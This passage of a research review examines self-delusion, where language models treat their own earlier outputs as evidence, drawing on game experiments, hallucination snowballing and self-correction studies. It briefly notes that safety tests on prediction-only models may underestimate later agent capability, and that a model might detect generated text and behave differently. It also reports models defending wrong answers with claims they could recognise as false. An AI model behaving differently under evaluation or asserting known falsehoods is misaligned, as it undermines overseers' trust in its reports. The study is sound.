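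The delusion measure compares the model's predicted probability that the lock has opened with the correct one, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. Before retraining, the measured value was 1.386, the same as for a model that is certain of success when the true chance is 1/4. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the value to 0.177, but the success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins in 10,240 games, and over that many games a difference this small could well be chance.

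So the model became much better at judging whether it had opened the lock, but hardly any better at opening it. This is not too surprising, since the code changes every game and retraining could not reveal it. A player who sets the first ten switches correctly and then flips each of the others once will try six of the 32 possible endings, and succeed about 19% of the time. Both results are close to that. In principle, a model that recognises it may have failed can keep trying other combinations, but there is little sign that this helped here. The expert games were still useful, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

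For tic-tac-toe, Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, then asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. They retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. It went first in all of these games. They repeated the experiment four times. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The incoherence figures measure how much the model's play changes when the operator requests a win.

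| Rounds of retraining | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round, though perfect play against a random opponent would score close to 1. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and for a model going first it ended slightly higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which only establishes that incoherence disappears in the limit. But it means the experiment doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better scores. The model may simply have learned from examples of winning play.

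Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only simple cases, with a hidden fact at a single step and finitely many states and actions. They did not test a full-scale language model. They conjecture that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompting to perform well.

### What this could mean for AI safety

If these results carry over to larger systems, a bigger predictor trained on more of the same data will keep both faults when it acts. Training it on its own attempts could make it a more capable agent without teaching it many new facts, so safety tests on a model trained only to predict might underestimate how capable an agent a developer could make from it. The experiments only weakly support a large jump in capability, because the gains in tic-tac-toe were modest and the success rate on the padlock barely changed. Developers of AI assistants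 already train models on their own outputs, so the warning applies mainly to tests done before that stage.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers could deliberately preserve such limits to aid oversight, by designing training data that leads a model to simulate agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can control.

Their work is related to a popular view of language models that the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in *Simulators* (2022). Janus compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics, which have no goals but govern animals that do. Similarly, the model is a rule for continuing text and has no goals itself, but the characters it produces (simulacra) can behave as if they do. Bereska and Gavves, who also regard such models as simulators, add that agents can arise either as simulacra or through further training with reinforcement learning.

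Janus uses the decision transformer as an example of a predictor that can outperform the players it learned from. The card game supports this, since the model wins more often than the random players, but it also shows that the model can fall well short of the best play. Janus also asks what happens when training text omits information that shaped what came next, which is the situation the 2021 paper describes, and notes that most of a language model's training text has such omissions.

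A perfect simulator of text can still be a deluded agent. If a model trained on the two-box records generates a whole episode, including what is in the box, the episode will show someone opening a box and finding the prize, with each box equally likely to be chosen. This accurately simulates the records. Predicting that the chosen box holds the prize causes a problem only when the model opens a real box, whose contents don't depend on what it has written.

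In the comments on *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka argues that the essay's central claim is wrong and has led people to overconfident conclusions about what happens inside these models. Rohin Shah replies that the claim is broadly correct, and defends it as a rough guide to models trained only to predict. The guide is to predict such a model's output by working out which process most likely produced the text so far, and what that process would write next. If the model wrote part of that text, its own words count as evidence about the process under this rule, which is how self-delusion starts.

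Another objection, from *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, is that a model can be very good at prediction and still bad at long rollouts, in which it keeps extending its own text. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability at every step to a special token that never occurs in real text, and repeats it forever once it has appeared. This barely affects the model's prediction score, because real text never contains the token. But a passage of 1,000 generated tokens will contain it with probability 0.99996. Small errors can therefore ruin a long rollout, because a model trained on human text is never scored on how it continues after its own mistakes.

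This problem affects only imperfect predictors, whereas self-delusion can affect a perfect one. Both could occur in a long conversation, and repetition alone is not enough to tell them apart. The same critique points out that a model might detect that it is reading generated text and behave differently, without this affecting its prediction score. Hubinger and colleagues discuss that possibility in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an essay series that uses the term "predictor" instead of "simulator".

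*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives a simpler reason to prefer that term. When asked to review a nonexistent film as a truthful character, a language model may write a confident review, although a truthful person would say they didn't know the film. People who publish film reviews have usually seen the film, so a model that predicts their words will write as if it had seen the film too.

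## Language models that build on their own errors

Researchers call a language model's false statements hallucinations, and an invented film review is a typical example. The 2021 argument could explain only some of them, because it covers what happens after a first false statement but not why the model made that statement.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has to answer a question about a research paper but has no information about who wrote it. It guesses at random that the author was Maxwell. It then predicts how a text that names Maxwell as the author would continue. People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model continues as if the guess were correct.

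To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten equally likely authors, and people who name one are right 95% of the time. If a person wrote "Maxwell", the probability that Maxwell is the author is 95%, but if the model drew the name at random, the probability is still 10%. A self-deluded model uses 95% in both cases.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "delusion" differently, to mean a false answer that a model gives with high confidence. Such an answer may be the first thing the model writes, so it does not have to result from the model misinterpreting its own earlier words.

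### Wrong answers and their explanations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested GPT-4 and the older model behind ChatGPT on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer. After a wrong answer, they justified it with false claims, such as that 9677 is 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about these claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and the older model 67%.

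So the models often made claims that they could recognise as false. Asking them to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained such a claim. These figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. Within each set of questions the correct answer was always the same, and GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right, which suggests a strong bias towards the wrong answer.

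Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to consistency. A model learns to continue text coherently, and an explanation that contradicts the answer would be incoherent. Self-delusion could produce the same effect, because a person who writes that a number isn't prime usually has a factor in mind. In the flight questions, however, the prompt lists every flight, so a perfect predictor would determine that there was no route, whatever it had already written. Self-delusion could arise here only because the model can't work out the answer in one step.

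Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for a similar effect in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. This is misleading, because the bigger models made fewer errors in both cases. As the models grew, the error rate fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim and, the ratios imply, from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported one. The ratio rose because the first rate fell faster.

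The ratio also doesn't prove that one false claim causes the next. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, and a model that knows little about it may get both wrong independently. Chakrabarti found the same pattern within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another experiment used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, so it is still unclear how much the first false claim contributed to the second. A better test would replace the first false claim with a true one and then let the original model continue unaided.

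Chakrabarti also measured how much the meaning of a claim varied when the model generated it repeatedly. The meaning varied about 30% less for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. This fits the Maxwell example, in which the model becomes more confident after its guess, but a preference for consistency would have the same effect.

### Histories full of mistakes

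Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, controlled the earlier errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, so the model wasn't penalised for starting from a wrong total.

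Accuracy fell as the share of errors in a model's history rose. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They do not cite the 2021 paper.

The effect resembles self-delusion, but the prompt contains all the numbers, so the model has no hidden fact about them to misjudge. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts toward "a personality that makes errors". A text full of mistakes probably has a careless author, who will probably make more. If the model wrote those mistakes itself, this inference treats the model's own output as evidence about a hidden fact, the author's carelessness, as self-delusion does. But a model deluded about Maxwell becomes surer of Maxwell, while a model that imitates a careless author makes new mistakes about other things,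 as happened with the running totals.

The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models from the same range and found that a counter that only went up by one each turn stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Or the models may ignore the history, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The second explanation is at least plausible, because a model without thinking also improved when the researchers kept only its most recent turns. Asking models to recheck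 their earlier answers had mixed results.

Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts at three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning happens in realistic work. They judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it. This is weak evidence, because an agent can repeat a mistake for many reasons and, as they acknowledge, the correctness of a step in these tasks is partly subjective.

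An agent's mistakes can change the files or databases it is working on, and removing them from its history doesn't undo those changes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of such edits on two much newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They had each model continue 319 unfinished tasks in which another model had saved a wrong value. With a truthful note about the mistake, the models got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% with a note that contained no information. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value but left the wrong one in place, which lowered the score from 50% to 44%.

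A false history can therefore still mislead recent models. But this isn't self-delusion, because the researchers had also forged the confirmation that the value was saved, and a sensible agent would normally trust such a message. The result mainly shows the risk of tidying up an agent's records without fixing what it did.

Feedback from outside a model can limit the damage from its errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents often fail to notice their own mistakes but recover because their environment exposes those mistakes. Agents that operate a computer's screen notice their mistakes but get less of this feedback and tend to stay stuck. This fits the argument in the 2021 paper that good observations can outweigh false evidence from a model's own actions.

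### The same mistake from a user

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own answer and in a user's message. The errors ranged from getting 1 + 1 wrong to faulty steps in longer mathematical problems. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, moving the error from the user's message to the model's answer reduced the rate of correct final answers by 64.5% on average. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot.

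Tsui attributes this to a lack of self-correction in the training data. In five common sets of example answers, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two sets generated by reasoning models the median was 30 and 170. The 2021 argument also seems to predict the behavior, since the assistant's answers in training data are mostly right and users are often confused, which makes text in the assistant's turn more reliable. But that argument doesn't fit a model that writes "3" for 1 + 1 and then stops, because the model has surely not come to believe that answer.

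Two experiments support this. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, most of them not about mathematics, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Qwen3-14B, for instance, reached the right answer 12% of the time without thinking, 87% with "Wait", and 84% with thinking switched on. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot.

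These results show that a model may fail to correct its own error even when it can produce the right answer. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because Tsui inserted the errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to produce the right answer for the rest.

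Rates of self-correction are also hard to compare between models. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. The better model's few remaining errors may have been harder to find, so its lower rate does not necessarily mean that it relied more on its own earlier output.

Tsui's comparison also changes only the label on the text, not who wrote it, so it does not test whether models can recognise their own writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that many can. They measured how uncertain models were about each next word while reading answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of five chat models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest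 in those with about 70 billion.

A model trained only to predict text showed almost no such difference. In OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the difference appeared with fine-tuning on example answers, at first only for text in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to other text. When asked, models could also report that someone else had written the beginning of their answer. In experiments with inserted errors, a model may therefore respond differently than it would to its own errors.

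Recognising its own writing could in principle help a model avoid self-delusion, perhaps without the two versions of every token that Ortega and colleagues thought necessary. But G. and Lindsey measured confidence about the next word, not about facts, so they did not show that models discount their own words as evidence. Part of the recognition also seems to come from how surprising each word is. A random guess such as "Maxwell" may be surprising even to the model that wrote it, so recognition could be weakest for guesses, where it would be most useful.

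### How to tell the explanations apart

Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on text written by others and generating from the model's own earlier text, may also contribute to these results. A model that was never trained to continue text containing its own mistakes may do so badly. Unlike self-delusion, this problem should shrink as the model's writing becomes more like its training text.

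*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through word associations, with a false premise making a false conclusion more likely much as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. This may describe how a network conditions on earlier text, which would make it compatible with self-delusion as an explanation.

Researchers could separate self-delusion from the other accounts by varying what the writers of the training text knew. For example, they could train two small models on texts about invented papers. Each text would name one of ten possible authors, and a library record would then give the true one. The writers would be right 95% of the time in the first model's texts and would choose at random in the second's, with the wording otherwise the same.

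Each model would then guess the author of a new paper, and the researchers would measure the probability it assigned to the library record agreeing with its guess. The correct probability is 10% for both. If self-delusion is the cause, the first model will give 95% and the second 10%. Exposure bias would not predict this difference, because the guesses look like ordinary training text to both models. Nor would the careless-author account, because nothing in the guesses is visibly wrong. A general preference for consistency should affect both models about equally.

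Vuorio and colleagues did something similar by varying the randomness of the bandit expert. None of the language-model experiments described here varied what the writers knew, so they can't show how much of the snowballing is self-delusion.

### Answers the learner could not have known

A model's first false statement can also result from training on answers by writers who know more than it does. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on example answers written by people or stronger models. Suppose the writers know who wrote every paper they are asked about, but the model knows only some of those authors. The examples then teach the model to give a name even when asked about a paper it has never come across, instead of saying that it doesn't know. Leo Gao made this argument in the post *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021), and John Schulman, a co-founder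 of OpenAI, made a similar one in a 2023 lecture.

As in the 2021 paper, the learner imitates someone who knows more than it does. But here the harm comes before the model has written anything it could mistake for evidence. The overconfident students in the self-distillation studies have the same problem. A model can also make both errors in turn, first learning to guess and then treating its guess as a fact.

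Adding examples of answering "I don't know" would help only if they matched the gaps in the learner's own knowledge, which differ from model to model. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by scoring the model's own answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80% sure would score 0 on average by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0), so it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. This method still requires a way to check whether the answers are right.

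### Does further training remove the delusion?

Two works that build on the 2021 paper disagree about whether training on human feedback solves this problem. Andreea Esanu's *Scrutinizing the foundations* (2024) argues that it reduces exposure bias but leaves the confounding in place, because it doesn't teach a model to distinguish its own words from observations. Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model on its own outputs can and often does remove self-delusion, and they name human-feedback training as one such method.

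Esanu offers no experiments. The main example is a reading list from ChatGPT that gave Ludwig Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book by Saul Kripke. According to Esanu, the model picked an author it associated with the topic and then treated its choice as evidence about the title. But a good predictor that had just written "Wittgenstein" would continue with a book he wrote, so the mistake looks more like poor prediction than self-delusion.

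In proposing a remedy, Esanu also mistakenly likens counterfactual teaching to teacher forcing, in which a model in training always continues from the correct earlier text. Teacher forcing causes exposure bias, as Esanu's first section explains, whereas counterfactual teaching is on-policy. Esanu is also wrong that both methods need a recurrent network, since the 2021 proof applies to any sufficiently flexible model.

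The paper's philosophical conclusion draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody can follow a rule privately, because thinking that one was following it would then be the same as following it. Esanu accepts that a language model therefore can't have a private language in the strict sense, but suggests that a model that treats its own actions as observations is solipsistic in a weaker sense, and that its language will move further from human language each time it is retrained on its own text. This prediction goes beyond the 2021 paper, which says only that such retraining would confirm a model's existing biases. The prediction also assumes that nothing outside the model corrects it, but users' objections, failed software tests and human ratings can all correct it, though imperfectly.

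Douglas and colleagues have better evidence, but it comes from small games. In their padlock game, retraining nearly removed the delusion because it showed the model the true results of its own attempts. They did not test human-feedback training on a language model. In that kind of training, raters score the model's answers but may not know whether the answers are true.

If the raters check who wrote the paper, a confident paragraph about Maxwell will usually score badly and the model will learn to avoid building on guesses, but training will reward the same paragraph if they don't check and they like confident answers. Even if they check, the model may learn only to write more cautiously, without learning that its own words are poor evidence. So Esanu is right that human feedback doesn't necessarily remove the confounding, and Douglas and colleagues are right that training on a model's own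 outputs can remove it when the feedback is accurate.

Some improvements may not require training on a model's own outputs, however. The reasoning examples that reduced the blind spot in Tsui's experiment came from other models, and OLMo-3 first became able to recognise its own text after training on prepared answers. Neither result measures self-delusion directly, but both suggest that the content of the examples can matter as much as their source.
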